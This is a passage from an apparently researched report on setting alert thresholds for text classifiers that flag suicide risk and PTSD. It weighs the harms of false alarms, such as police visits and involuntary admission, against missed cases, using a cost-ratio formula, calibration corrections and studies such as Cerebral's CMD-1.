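Police can become involved even when the first response was only to give a helpline number. The American suicide lifeline tells its staff to use the least invasive intervention possible, but requires them to start an "active rescue" when a caller is at imminent risk and will not or cannot act to prevent a suicide. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Learning from Grassroots Responses*, this often means sending police without the caller's consent. OpenAI has said it is working out when to contact the police itself, for example if a teenager's life seems to be in imminent danger and it can't reach a parent.

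The worst outcome of a police visit is a shooting. Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, identified 2,454 people whom American police shot between 2015 and 2020 in encounters involving signs of mental illness or substance use. Two-thirds of them died. Of all those shot, 245 had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour, and 91 of the shootings followed a welfare check. A clinician or other non-police responder was present in 1% of cases. The study has no figure for the number of visits, so these counts don't give a risk per visit. That risk is probably small, since the United States has many welfare checks and only about 15 of these shootings a year followed one.

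Force short of shooting is more common. *Who you gonna call?*, a study of police reports about people with psychosis, found that officers used some technique to apprehend the person in 24% of events and arrested 11% of patients. These figures may be too high for people flagged by a text classifier, few of whom will have psychosis. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one participant described being beaten and handcuffed by police on some occasions and treated kindly by two officers on another. The participant remained very frightened.

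Some people in crisis get more care after the police attend. *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises* found that regular care contacts rose from an average of 3.4 in the month before a crisis to 7.4 in the month after. The increase was larger when officers had called mental health services or taken the person to a crisis centre. Contacts would probably have risen after a crisis anyway, and a person who was never in crisis can't benefit from a visit in this way.

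Police forces disagree about whether to respond to suicide calls. Police Chief Magazine discusses small and midsized departments in California that have stopped answering some of these calls because of the danger and legal liability, although according to the article, no known research shows that police presence makes a violent response more likely.

### Involuntary admission

Schools in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger. A lawyer who works on such cases said that many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

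The best evidence on the effects of involuntary admission comes from adults. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines 16,630 first evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Emergency doctors usually take the next most urgent case on a shared list, so chance largely decides which doctor a patient sees. Doctors' admission rates varied from 64% near the bottom of the range to 93% near the top. The study used these differences to estimate the effect of admission, because doctors try to admit people at greater risk and simply comparing those admitted with those released would be misleading. The estimate applies to people whom some doctors would admit and others would release, who made up 43% of the sample.

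In this group, admission roughly doubled the harms it was supposed to prevent. If doctors had released these patients, 1.1% would have died by suicide or overdose within three months, and 3.3% would have been charged with a violent crime. Admission raised these rates by 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively.

Lost work and housing may explain part of the increase. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after evaluation, about 19% of what employed patients had earned in the quarter before. Among people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter in the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the following month. Elsewhere, commitment can also bring stigma, the loss of gun rights, difficulty keeping custody of children and exclusion from some professions.

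These are preliminary results from one county, where doctors admitted 78% of the people they evaluated. In a county that admits fewer people, patients whom only some doctors would admit might benefit from admission. The estimates don't cover children, or patients whom every doctor would admit. They also depend on the assumption that the choice of emergency doctor affects patients only through the decision to admit, an assumption Emanuel and colleagues could support but not prove.

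If doctors admit someone whom a classifier has wrongly flagged, that person will probably be a patient whom only some doctors would admit. Taken at face value, the study implies about one extra death within three months for every 100 such admissions. So a false alarm can lead to a death, as a missed case can, and a service whose alerts often end in admission needs a much higher threshold than one that sends a phone number.

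A false alarm that ends with a doctor sending the person home is harder to assess. When the call comes from family, friends or others who are not doctors or police, a randomly assigned official decides whether to order an evaluation. Some officials approve 73% of these calls, while others approve 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used these differences to look for harm from the evaluation itself and found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges. But the estimates were very noisy and pointed towards harm, so they don't show that an unnecessary evaluation is safe.

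### Labels that follow people

A false alarm for PTSD can damage a person's reputation at work, though it seldom brings the police. Hoge, Castro and colleagues (2004) surveyed American soldiers and marines before or after they served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Among those who screened positive for a mental disorder, 65% thought others would see them as weak if they sought care, and half thought it would harm their careers. The survey did not test whether careers actually suffered. A soldier wrongly flagged for PTSD has the same reasons to worry and no need for PTSD treatment.

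How long a flag lasts depends on where it is recorded. If the service deletes the flag once a reviewer rejects it, the person may never know it existed. If the service copies it into a health record, personnel file or school disciplinary log, later readers may mistake it for a diagnosis, particularly when the entry reads "PTSD" instead of "scored above the threshold on a language model". The person may not be able to correct a record they have never seen.

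### What people stop writing

False alarms can also change the behaviour of people the classifier has never flagged. When people learn that certain words trigger a response they fear, some will stop using those words, and those who need help have the most reason to do so.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compared American soldiers' answers in the army's routine post-deployment health screening with their answers in an anonymous survey. Depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common in the anonymous answers. The soldiers reported fewer problems on a form with their name on it, and a classifier that reads messages from named accounts faces a similar problem.

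Users of crisis lines describe the same caution. One respondent to a survey reported by Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, didn't know which words might lead staff to call the police and said the hotline gave no information about how it decided. The people who answered the survey were probably more likely than most to have had a bad experience, so it can't show how common this fear is.

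The same fear helped to end Samaritans Radar, a free app that Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched on 29 October 2014. Anyone who signed up received an email when a person they followed on Twitter posted one of a list of phrases, such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". The app scanned people's posts without their consent and did not tell them when it sent an alert about them. Critics pointed out that a stalker or a bully could sign up and learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Some Twitter users with mental health problems said that they would post less or lock their accounts. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following year.

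Users objected even though the posts were public and the charity had a long record of helping people in distress. Much of their objection was to being watched at all, so better precision alone would not have saved the app. But because the app matched ordinary phrases, many of its alerts would have concerned people who were only having a bad day.

Even a small drop in disclosure can cancel the gain from a lower threshold. In the earlier example, 220 of 1,000 people who will die by suicide write about their suicidal thoughts, and raising recall from 91% to 98% finds about 15 more of those 220. If the extra false alarms lead 16 of the 220 to stop writing about them, the gain is lost, and the published recall will not reflect this.

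### False alarms that are partly true

Some people a tool wrongly flags do need help. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group*, tested this with questionnaires that Norwegian adolescents completed in 1992 and 1994. They trained a model to identify those who reported a past suicide attempt in 1992. Its false positives had reported no attempt, but their answers on matters such as depression, loneliness and family life resembled those of adolescents who had. In 1994, the false positives were between 3 and 7 times as likely as the correctly unflagged group to report a first attempt.

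The risk among false positives depended on the threshold. At a specificity of 60%, they had 2.96 times the risk of the unflagged group, and at 97.5% they had 7.22 times. Stricter thresholds also left false positives whose symptoms were closer to those of the true cases. The study is therefore weak support for a low threshold, because the extra false positives that come with higher recall are the ones at lowest risk. The two ratios allow a rough comparison, assuming that similar shares of each group answered the second questionnaire. False positives flagged by the strict threshold had about 11 times the risk of adolescents whom neither threshold flagged. Those flagged only by the loose threshold had about 2.4 times the risk, and there were 15 times as many of them. The 7.22 estimate is uncertain, with a lower confidence limit of 3.06.

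Even when false positives have a high relative risk, most of them may not attempt suicide. Suppose 2% of the unflagged adolescents attempt suicide for the first time within two years. If false positives had 7 times that risk, 86% of them would make no attempt in that time. At 3 times the risk, 94% would make none. The finding may also not apply to screening from text. The Norwegian model used a long list of lasting risk factors, and Haghish and colleagues expect the pattern only where a model is accurate, has high specificity and uses predictors that contribute to suicide attempts over time. A program that reacts to the words "mental health" in a college essay meets none of these conditions.

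The second piece of evidence does come from text chats, at SafeUT, a crisis service based in Utah whose counsellors rate the suicide risk after each conversation. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, trained a language model on those ratings. In the test set, the model rated as higher risk 33 conversations that the counsellors had rated as lower risk. Four reviewers read all 33 and found signs of suicidality in 20, or 61%. Twelve involved referral to emergency services. Counsellors often handle several chats at once, and some of these apparent false alarms may have been the counsellor's mistake.

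The reviewers were less sure about how serious the risk was. They rated 13 of the 33 conversations as higher risk according to the results table, but the article's text gives 40% as the proportion rated lower risk. If the table is right, most of the false alarms were still false alarms on a second reading. Suicide also comes up often on a crisis line because guidelines tell counsellors to ask about it. The reviewers did not read the conversations that the model and the counsellors both rated as lower risk, so it is unknown how many of those also mentioned suicide. Among the 32 conversations that the model had missed, the reviewers agreed with the model on 15.

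Both studies give a service good reason to treat precision as an underestimate of how many flagged people could use support. They justify a friendly message or a counsellor's call to someone who is lonely or depressed but turns out not to be suicidal. But a 6% or even 14% chance of a first attempt within two years is not the imminent danger that could justify sending police or admitting someone against their will. The studies also don't show that contacting these people reduces their risk, since nobody in either study received help because of the model. A service that counts the benefits to false positives has to count the harms too, including those to the large majority who would never have attempted suicide.

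## Setting the threshold from the two costs

To set its threshold, a service needs to know how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In the earlier example, setting A is much better than setting B if a miss is 20 times as bad, but setting B is better if a miss is 200 times as bad. A short formula turns the cost ratio into a threshold, but it needs scores that behave like real probabilities and a ratio that someone can defend.

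### The formula

Suppose a classifier gives a person a probability p of being a true case. If the person is a case, flagging them does an amount of good, B. If not, it does an amount of harm, C. The expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C, so the service should flag the person when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The cost ratio R is B divided by C, or how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Dividing both sides by C gives p × R > 1 − p, and solving for p gives

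p > 1 / (1 + R)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 50% when R is 1, 4.8% when R is 20 and 0.5% when R is 200. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine as the "treatment threshold", according to *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, define B as the cost of a missed case minus the cost of a detected one, because detection doesn't undo all the harm. Their example is a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. They assume that 95 of every 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, and that 15 of every 100 still do when doctors detect it. B is therefore 80. Operating on a benign tumour causes severe complications in 5 of 100 women, so R is 80/5, or 16, and the threshold is about 6%. At that threshold the model has a recall of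 98% and a specificity of 61%. At 50%, where a miss and a false alarm count equally, its recall is 76% and its specificity 90%.

Saying that recall should come first implies only that R is above 1 and the threshold is below 50%. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about severe illness in general. Settings A and B both easily meet these conditions.

### Weak follow-up lowers the ratio

Early treatment prevents most of the harm from ovarian cancer, so subtracting the harm that remains makes little difference, but it makes a large difference for suicide risk. In the earlier chatbot example, the operator had to reach 125 correctly flagged users to prevent one attempt. An operator that sets R at 20 therefore treats preventing one attempt as worth 2,500 false alarms, if we leave aside any relief the help brings to the other 124 users.

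If half of the flagged users never answer, the operator has to flag 250 true cases to prevent one attempt. If the value of preventing an attempt and the cost of a false alarm stay the same, R falls to 10 and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. With no follow-up at all, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no alert is worth sending. Under this formula, a service whose follow-up is failing should raise its threshold until the follow-up improves, even though lowering it would catch more people.

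### Settings A and B again

The total cost of a setting is the number of missed cases times R, plus the number of false alarms. For the 100,000 people in the earlier example, 1,000 of them true cases, the totals are:

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost, R = 20 | Total cost, R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Setting A | 100 | 4,950 | 6,950 | 24,950 |
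| Setting B | 20 | 19,800 | 20,200 | 23,800 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |

When a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms (R = 20), setting B is slightly worse than not screening at all, even though it finds 98% of cases. At R = 200, it is the best of the four settings. It becomes the best at an R of about 186, because it raises about 186 extra false alarms for each extra case it finds.

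Overall precision can make a setting look right even when it adds a group of alerts that does more harm than good. Setting B's precision is 4.7%, almost exactly the threshold for R = 20, but this averages the people setting A already flags with the 14,930 whom only setting B flags. Of those 14,930 people, 80 (0.5%) are cases. At R = 20, the harm from the false alarms in this group far outweighs the benefit of finding the 80 cases, and it cancels the gain from the people setting A flags. A team should therefore check the precision of the last group it adds as well as its overall precision.

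The best choice also depends on prevalence. If only 100 of the 100,000 people are cases, setting A misses 10 and raises 4,995 false alarms, for a total cost of 5,195 at R = 20. Flagging nobody misses all 100 cases, for a total cost of 2,000. At this ratio and prevalence, a team would do better to switch the classifier off than to run it at setting A, though a higher threshold might still be worthwhile.

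### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula works only with calibrated scores, and many classifiers don't produce them because of how developers train them. Cases are rare, so developers often train on data with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and the model learns that half of all people are cases. Provided that cases and non-cases otherwise resemble those in the training data, this correction recovers the real odds:

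real odds = odds from the score × (odds of being a case in use / odds of being a case in the training data)

If a model is trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases and then used where 1% of people are cases, a raw score of 0.5 means a 1% probability of being a case. For R = 20, the threshold on the raw score should be about 0.83. A team that applied the formula's threshold of 0.048 directly to the raw score would flag people whose chance of being a case was as low as about 1 in 2,000, as if R were nearly 2,000. Kitchen and colleagues trained two versions of their suicide model on different mixes of cases and non-cases and compared them at the same threshold, which may explain much of the gap between them.

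The correction is simple, but few researchers make it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 such models. Developers had checked calibration for 15. They had artificially balanced the data for 41 and then recalibrated only one of those.

Some tools give no probability, such as a language model that answers yes or no. A team can still apply the cost ratio R by trying several settings on labelled data and choosing the one with the lowest total of R times the misses plus the false alarms. The labelled data should have the same proportion of cases as real use. If the proportion is higher, the team has to give the non-cases extra weight.

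### Asking people for a cost ratio

R is a judgement about harm, so someone has to supply it. The most direct method is to ask how many false alarms a person would accept to find one more case. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for a sensible upper and lower limit instead of a single figure, then checking how the model performs across that range. A team whose answers run from 10 to 100 can choose setting A over setting B without agreeing on a number, whereas a team whose answers run from 50 to 500 has to narrow its range first.

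In another method, from *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010), a physician rates from 0 to 100 how much they would regret failing to give necessary treatment and giving unnecessary treatment. A physician who answers 60 and 30 regrets the first mistake twice as much, so R is 2 and the threshold is 33%. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that this is quicker and easier than the standard methods in health economics. In one of those, the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would take to escape an illness. In another, the time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up.

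The two scales work better for ratios near 1 than for the higher ratios screening needs. To express R = 20, a physician has to answer 100 on one scale and 5 on the other. To express R = 200, the second answer would have to be 0.5.

Patients can answer such questions too. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of a terminally ill patient who considers missing a necessary hospice referral nine times worse than receiving an unnecessary one, which gives a threshold of 10%. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients', and that patients' judgements ultimately matter more.

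Economists can also try to calculate R by measuring the consequences of both errors in the same unit, but they haven't agreed on a unit for suicide prevention. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* found studies that counted suicides averted, life-years saved, healthy life-years gained, or attempts and suicides together, so their results are hard to compare.

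Another option is to show people complete outcomes and let them choose. "Twenty false alarms for one missed case" sounds modest, and few people can picture what it means for 100,000 users. Someone who prefers setting A to the other three rows in the table above has an R between 5.5 and 186, while someone who prefers setting B has an R between 186 and 3,960.

Statistical software will also supply a threshold if nobody gives it a cost ratio, but that threshold still implies one. A common method, the Youden index, picks the threshold where recall plus specificity is highest. For a calibrated model, this threshold equals the prevalence, so the implied R is 99 when 1% of people are cases and 2.3 when 30% are, however bad a miss is. *Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation*, a study of students contacting university counselling services, used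 a Youden threshold of about 0.13 as its reference. That implies an R of about 7, or seven false alarms for each student with suicidal thoughts. A counselling service might well accept more false alarms than that.

### How Cerebral set its threshold

To set the threshold for CMD-1, Cerebral's crisis detector, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many wrongly flagged messages they would review to avoid missing one true crisis. The group discussed the answers and settled on 20.

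The paper lists no patients among the six. The question also measured a false alarm only by the staff time it took. That is reasonable for Cerebral, where a specialist checked every alert, usually within a minute. The consequences of a miss were limited as well, because the message waited hours in the ordinary queue but was still answered. The ratio of 20 also covered four kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-injury, and a patient might have given a different number for each.

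With R = 20, the formula gives a threshold of 0.048. Swaminathan and colleagues instead searched for the score with the lowest total cost and got 0.01. In a calibrated model, that threshold would correspond to R = 99, about five times the value the stakeholders had agreed on.

The data partly explain the difference. Only 17 of 596 randomly sampled messages that had passed the filter were labelled as crises, but adding messages from the days before recorded crises raised the share to 32%. A team that accepts 20 false alarms for each crisis should flag nearly everything in a set with that share of crises.

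CMD-1 did so in its first test, on 481 of those messages. Its recall was 99% and its specificity 12%, so it missed 2 of 158 crises and raised 284 false alarms, for a total cost of 324 at R = 20. Flagging all 481 messages would have cost 323, so on that test the model was no better than having staff read everything.

The live test in October 2022 went much better, after Swaminathan and colleagues had retrained the model on all the labelled messages. The whole system had a recall of 97.5%. It raised about 780 alerts in the month, roughly 25 a day, and about 265 of the 780 were false. Precision was 66% overall and ranged from 48% to 85% on individual days. With the 17 misses they analysed, the total cost at R = 20 is about 600, compared with over 10,000 if the system had flagged nothing.

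The model overstated the odds of a crisis about fourfold in October, going by its reported calibration intercept of −1.43. If this holds at low scores, a message scoring 0.01 had about a 1 in 400 chance of being a crisis, and the right threshold for R = 20 was nearer 0.17. The paper acknowledges that training on so many crises would inflate the scores and produce extra false alarms, and calls this acceptable because of the 20-to-1 preference. But the threshold already includes that preference, so using it again to justify more false alarms counts it twice.

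The paper also reports that the median non-crisis message in October scored 0.019. If the threshold was 0.01, more than half of the non-crisis messages would have raised alerts, and specificity could not have been 97%. Either the median is wrong or the threshold in use was higher than reported.

The true recall may be lower than reported, because staff counted a miss only if the crisis reached a specialist by another route and assumed every other unflagged message was harmless. The paper also gives the number of crises the phrase filter missed as 4 in its text, which matches the filter's reported recall of 99%, but as 28 in a table. If the table is right, the filter's recall was 95%, and the whole system found about 93% of known crises.

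Response time fell from an average of over nine hours for all chat messages to a median of about ten minutes for flagged ones. These figures are not directly comparable, but the gain is still large. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure whether the faster response prevented any harm, so the benefit in their cost ratio is an estimate.

### Whether low precision rules out a tool

Researchers have argued about thresholds most openly over models that predict suicide from health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 such models covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most models classified at least 80% of people correctly, but for most, 1% or less of the people flagged later died by suicide. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

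In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) describe a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the people classed as high risk were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They argue that later prospective studies found much the same. They propose giving every patient an adequate standard of care instead of sorting patients by risk.

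Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, asked how high precision needs to be. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, among whom 175 in 100,000 attempt suicide each year. Everyone the model flagged had a short extra appointment, costing $76, and an offer of help. The help was either a safety plan with follow-up calls, which cost $96 and reduced attempts by 17%, or cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. Ross and colleagues counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each year of healthy life it gained.

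The calls were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of the people flagged would otherwise attempt suicide, and the therapy if at least 1.7% would. For suicide deaths, the thresholds were 0.07% and about 0.15%. At 95% specificity, existing models mostly exceed these thresholds, with a precision of 2% to 6% for attempts and 0.1% to 0.3% for deaths.

Their results fit the threshold formula. The required precision of 0.8% for the calls corresponds to an R of about 125, and the 1.7% for therapy to about 60, because therapy costs much more for each false alarm. When they halved or doubled the population's risk, the required precision for the calls only ranged from 0.77% to 0.81%. When they halved the effect of the calls, it doubled to 1.6%. The precision that makes an alert worth sending therefore depends on what happens after the alert and hardly at all on how rare suicide is.

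The two sides therefore mostly agree about the numbers, but they disagree about whether anyone can call a precision too low without saying what happens after an alert. A precision of 0.2% for suicide deaths is close to zero, as Belsher and colleagues say, but it is also above what Ross and colleagues require. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, side with Ross and colleagues, arguing that a low precision may not matter if a flag does no harm and the help that follows has other benefits. Fazel has an interest in the question because he helped to develop two of the models under discussion.

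Ross and colleagues make the stronger argument about precision, but their figures depend on assumptions that favour screening. The evidence that calls and therapy work comes mostly from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. No one had shown that they work for outpatients flagged by a model. The simulation also leaves out stigma and distress from false alarms and assumes that 99% of flagged people accept the calls. At a stricter limit of $50,000 per healthy year gained, a model with 95% specificity would need a recall of 57% to justify even the calls, and none of the three existing models they cite reaches that. Ross and colleagues recommend pilot studies and say it would be premature to use their results for large-scale adoption.

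The required precision is also a break-even point for a whole programme. If a service lowered its threshold until only 0.8% of its alerts were correct, the losses from its worse alerts would cancel the gains from its better ones, as happens in setting B at R = 20.

The same formula supports Nielssen and colleagues' proposal to offer help to everyone in clinics where the share of patients at risk is above 1 / (1 + R). Of people discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, well above the 4.8% threshold for R = 20. A model is useful there only if it can find patients whose risk is below 4.8%, or if the help is so expensive that R is much lower. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using prediction models for patients who have self-harmed, though Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that it considered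 only two studies. Perhaps one chatbot user in a thousand is at risk, and no one can offer calls to every user, so some selection is unavoidable.

A model with a low threshold is sometimes useful mainly for ruling people out. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* tested a risk calculator called OxMIS on 16,387 patients. With a threshold of 1%, it flagged 55% of those who died by suicide within a year, but only 2% of the patients it flagged died this way. It also ruled out 74% of patients, which could save staff many detailed assessments. The developers still removed the threshold from their online calculator, partly because so many of the deaths were among patients below it.

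### Thresholds set by capacity

Many health systems set the threshold without using a cost ratio. They flag as many people as their staff can help, starting with the highest scores. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, worked with seven American health systems whose leaders were considering cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of scores, weighing accuracy, staff capacity and how well the available help worked.

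Flagging the top 5% of scores has become a common choice. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths over the next 90 days. An attempt followed 5.4% of those visits, and a death 0.26%. A stricter cut-off raises precision but misses far more cases. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, flagging the top 1% of mental health visits gave a precision of 10% to 11% for attempts and a recall of 16% to 18%.

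Flagging a fixed share of people still implies a cost ratio, as the results of *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* show. The first three columns give the paper's figures for suicide within 180 days of discharge. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the precision among the patients added at each step.

| Patients flagged | Recall | Precision | Precision among those added |
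|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 45% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Top 10% | 79% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Top 20% | 91% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Raising the share of patients flagged from 5% to 10% adds people whose risk is almost as high as that of the first group, so a hospital that can afford the first 5% should probably fund the next 5% too. Going from 10% to 20% identifies one more patient who will die for about every 500 extra false alarms. A hospital that stops at 5% for lack of staff gives up much more benefit per false alarm avoided than one that stops at 10%.

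The formula can include capacity limits. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm does more harm because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. This lowers R and raises the threshold. But a service should work out both the threshold its staff can handle and the one its cost ratio implies. If the second would flag twice as many people, the gap measures how many people the service judges worth helping but cannot reach, and publishing only "the top 5%" hides this.

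Flagging a fixed share of people also ignores differences in need. Flagging the top 5% of scores selects the same number of people in a month with many crises as in a quiet one, and the cutoff corresponds to a lower risk in primary care, where suicide attempts are rarer, than in a mental health clinic.

At the other extreme, a service may be willing to accept so many false alarms that it can screen everyone without a model. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* tested a model for people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. Below a threshold of 0.06% (an R of about 1,700), the model was no better than screening everyone. At 0.15% (an R of about 670), it was better, and it identified 69% of those who harmed themselves or died by suicide within 30 days.

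### Different thresholds for different responses

Because R depends on the response, a service that responds in several ways needs several thresholds for the same score. Simon and colleagues suggest a structured risk assessment when the predicted risk of a suicide attempt over 90 days is above 5%, and a safety plan and advice on removing the means of self-harm when it is above 10%. These thresholds imply cost ratios of 19 and 9. The same health systems already recommended the assessment for patients whose answers to the PHQ-9 suicide item implied a risk of 2% to 3%, a ratio of 32 to 49. They were therefore willing to accept more false alarms from the questionnaire than Simon and colleagues proposed accepting from the model for the same assessment.

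Responses that may be coercive need a much higher threshold because a false alarm can do serious harm. If a service judges an unnecessary police visit a quarter as bad as failing to send help to someone who needs it, R is 4 and the threshold is 20%. Only 15% of all alerts in Setting A are correct, so the service could not justify sending the police to everyone it flags, although the same alerts would easily justify a helpline message or a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If the response does more harm than good even to people who are true cases, as involuntary admission seems to for some patients, B is negative and no threshold justifies it.

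The right threshold can also differ between two people with the same score. Seyedsalehi and Fazel give the example of a patient with strong support from family or friends, whom a clinician might refer or admit only at a higher risk. A program that reads one message usually can't determine whether the writer lives alone.

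## Building a classifier that misses few cases

A service can use a cost ratio to set the threshold on its existing classifier. Developers who want fewer missed cases usually change the classifier as well, by training it differently, rewording its prompt or adding a second model. Some of these changes make it better at telling cases from non-cases, but others only make it flag more people, which lowering the threshold would do without the extra work.

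Comparing two versions of a classifier at the same false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) shows whether the new one is better or just uses a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold from setting A to setting B raises recall from 90% to 98% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Suppose a developer retrains the classifier and reports 98% recall. If the false alarm rate is now 20%, the retraining achieved no more than lowering the threshold would have. If it is still 5%, the classifier is better, and at 1% prevalence it finds 80 more people per 100,000 screened with no extra false alarms. AUROC gives a rough check, because it depends only on how the scores rank people, which a new threshold doesn't change.

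### Weighting missed cases and copying them

A classifier learns by adjusting its coefficients to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. For one text the usual loss is

loss = −[y × log(q) + (1 − y) × log(1 − q)]

where y is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, and q is the score. To discourage missed cases, developers multiply the first term by a weight w. Take a group of similar texts of which a share p are cases. Without the weight, the loss is lowest when q equals p, so the score is a probability. With the weight, it is lowest when

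q = (w × p) / (w × p + 1 − p)

which multiplies the odds by w. Flagging every text with q above 0.5 then means flagging whenever p is above 1 / (1 + w). This is the threshold formula again, with w in place of the cost ratio R. Training with a weight of 20 and flagging above 0.5 should therefore produce much the same alerts as ordinary training and a threshold of 4.8%. A team that does both, training with a weight of 20 and then flagging above 4.8%, acts as if R were 400.

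Oversampling adds copies of the cases to the training data. Including each case 20 times has the same effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 20. Undersampling discards non-cases until the two groups are the same size. SMOTE creates artificial cases by averaging between real ones.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. A logistic regression trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers at the default threshold of 0.5, with a specificity of 96%. Resampling raised recall to around 70% and cut specificity to around 76%. So did leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to 0.19. AUROC was 0.79 or 0.80 whatever they did. The resampled models also overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold,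 and in simulations where only 1% of people were cases, about ninetyfold or more. Undersampling did some extra damage in the simulations, often lowering AUROC, because it throws information away.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with several kinds of model. Oversampling lowered AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.010, and all three made the predicted risks less accurate. None of the datasets contained mental health text. Weighting might help more when a large language model is trained on only a few hundred posts, because ordinary training can end before the model has learned much from the rare cases. Developers who believe this should compare the weighted model with an unweighted one at a lower threshold, but few do.

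### Getting a score from a language model

A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to lower. The service therefore gets one recall and one specificity, which imply a weighting of missed cases against false alarms that nobody chose.

The score does exist inside the model. Before writing a word, a language model computes a raw number, or logit, for every token it could write next. Chen and colleagues took the logits for "0" (no PTSD) and "1" (PTSD) and converted them:

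p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

A team can do this with any model it runs itself, and with commercial models whose interface returns token probabilities. Otherwise, the team can ask the model the same question several times and count the yes answers, as the auditors of the Ash chatbot did, though four runs give only five possible scores.

The conversion works less well if the model reasons before it answers, because the written reasoning largely determines the answer. When Chen and colleagues fed the reasoning back to the model and then read the logits, AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.841 for the same model answering directly.

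Being able to adjust the threshold on the model's score made a large difference for one of their prompts, which gave the model the symptom criteria and two example transcripts. At a threshold of 0.5, it had a recall of 93% and a precision of 48%. At 0.985, both were 71%. On their 189 interviews, the higher threshold missed about 11 more people with PTSD and removed about 40 false alarms. If 1% of people had PTSD instead of 30%, it would remove around 140 false alarms for every extra case it missed. At that rate, a service that considers a missed case as bad as 20 false alarms should prefer the higher threshold, and one that considers it as bad as 200 should prefer the lower.

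These scores are not probabilities, since the better balance came at a cutoff of 0.985 and more than 40% of the participants without PTSD scored above 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that the scores rose with the severity of symptoms and took this as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated, but scores can rank people correctly even when they are all far too high.

### The Kent State interviews

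*AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, Kent State University, 2025) shows how misleading recall can be when a model answers only yes or no. The study used 553 interviews with American adults who had taken part in research on stressful life events. Interviewers asked everyone the same five questions: what they did yesterday, a recent difficult experience, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event and a pleasant one. Participants spoke for up to three minutes on each. The labels for depression, PTSD and anxiety came from structured clinical interviews, which are a stronger reference standard than questionnaires.

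Zhu and colleagues use recall as a primary measure because a missed case may delay treatment. They also report accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. LLaMA-3, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, read each transcript in pieces of 512 tokens and answered yes or no with no training on the task. For PTSD, its recall was 98% and its accuracy was 25%. GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, had a recall of 19% and an accuracy of 81%.

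The paper gives no precision, but anyone can recover it from the other two scores:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1)

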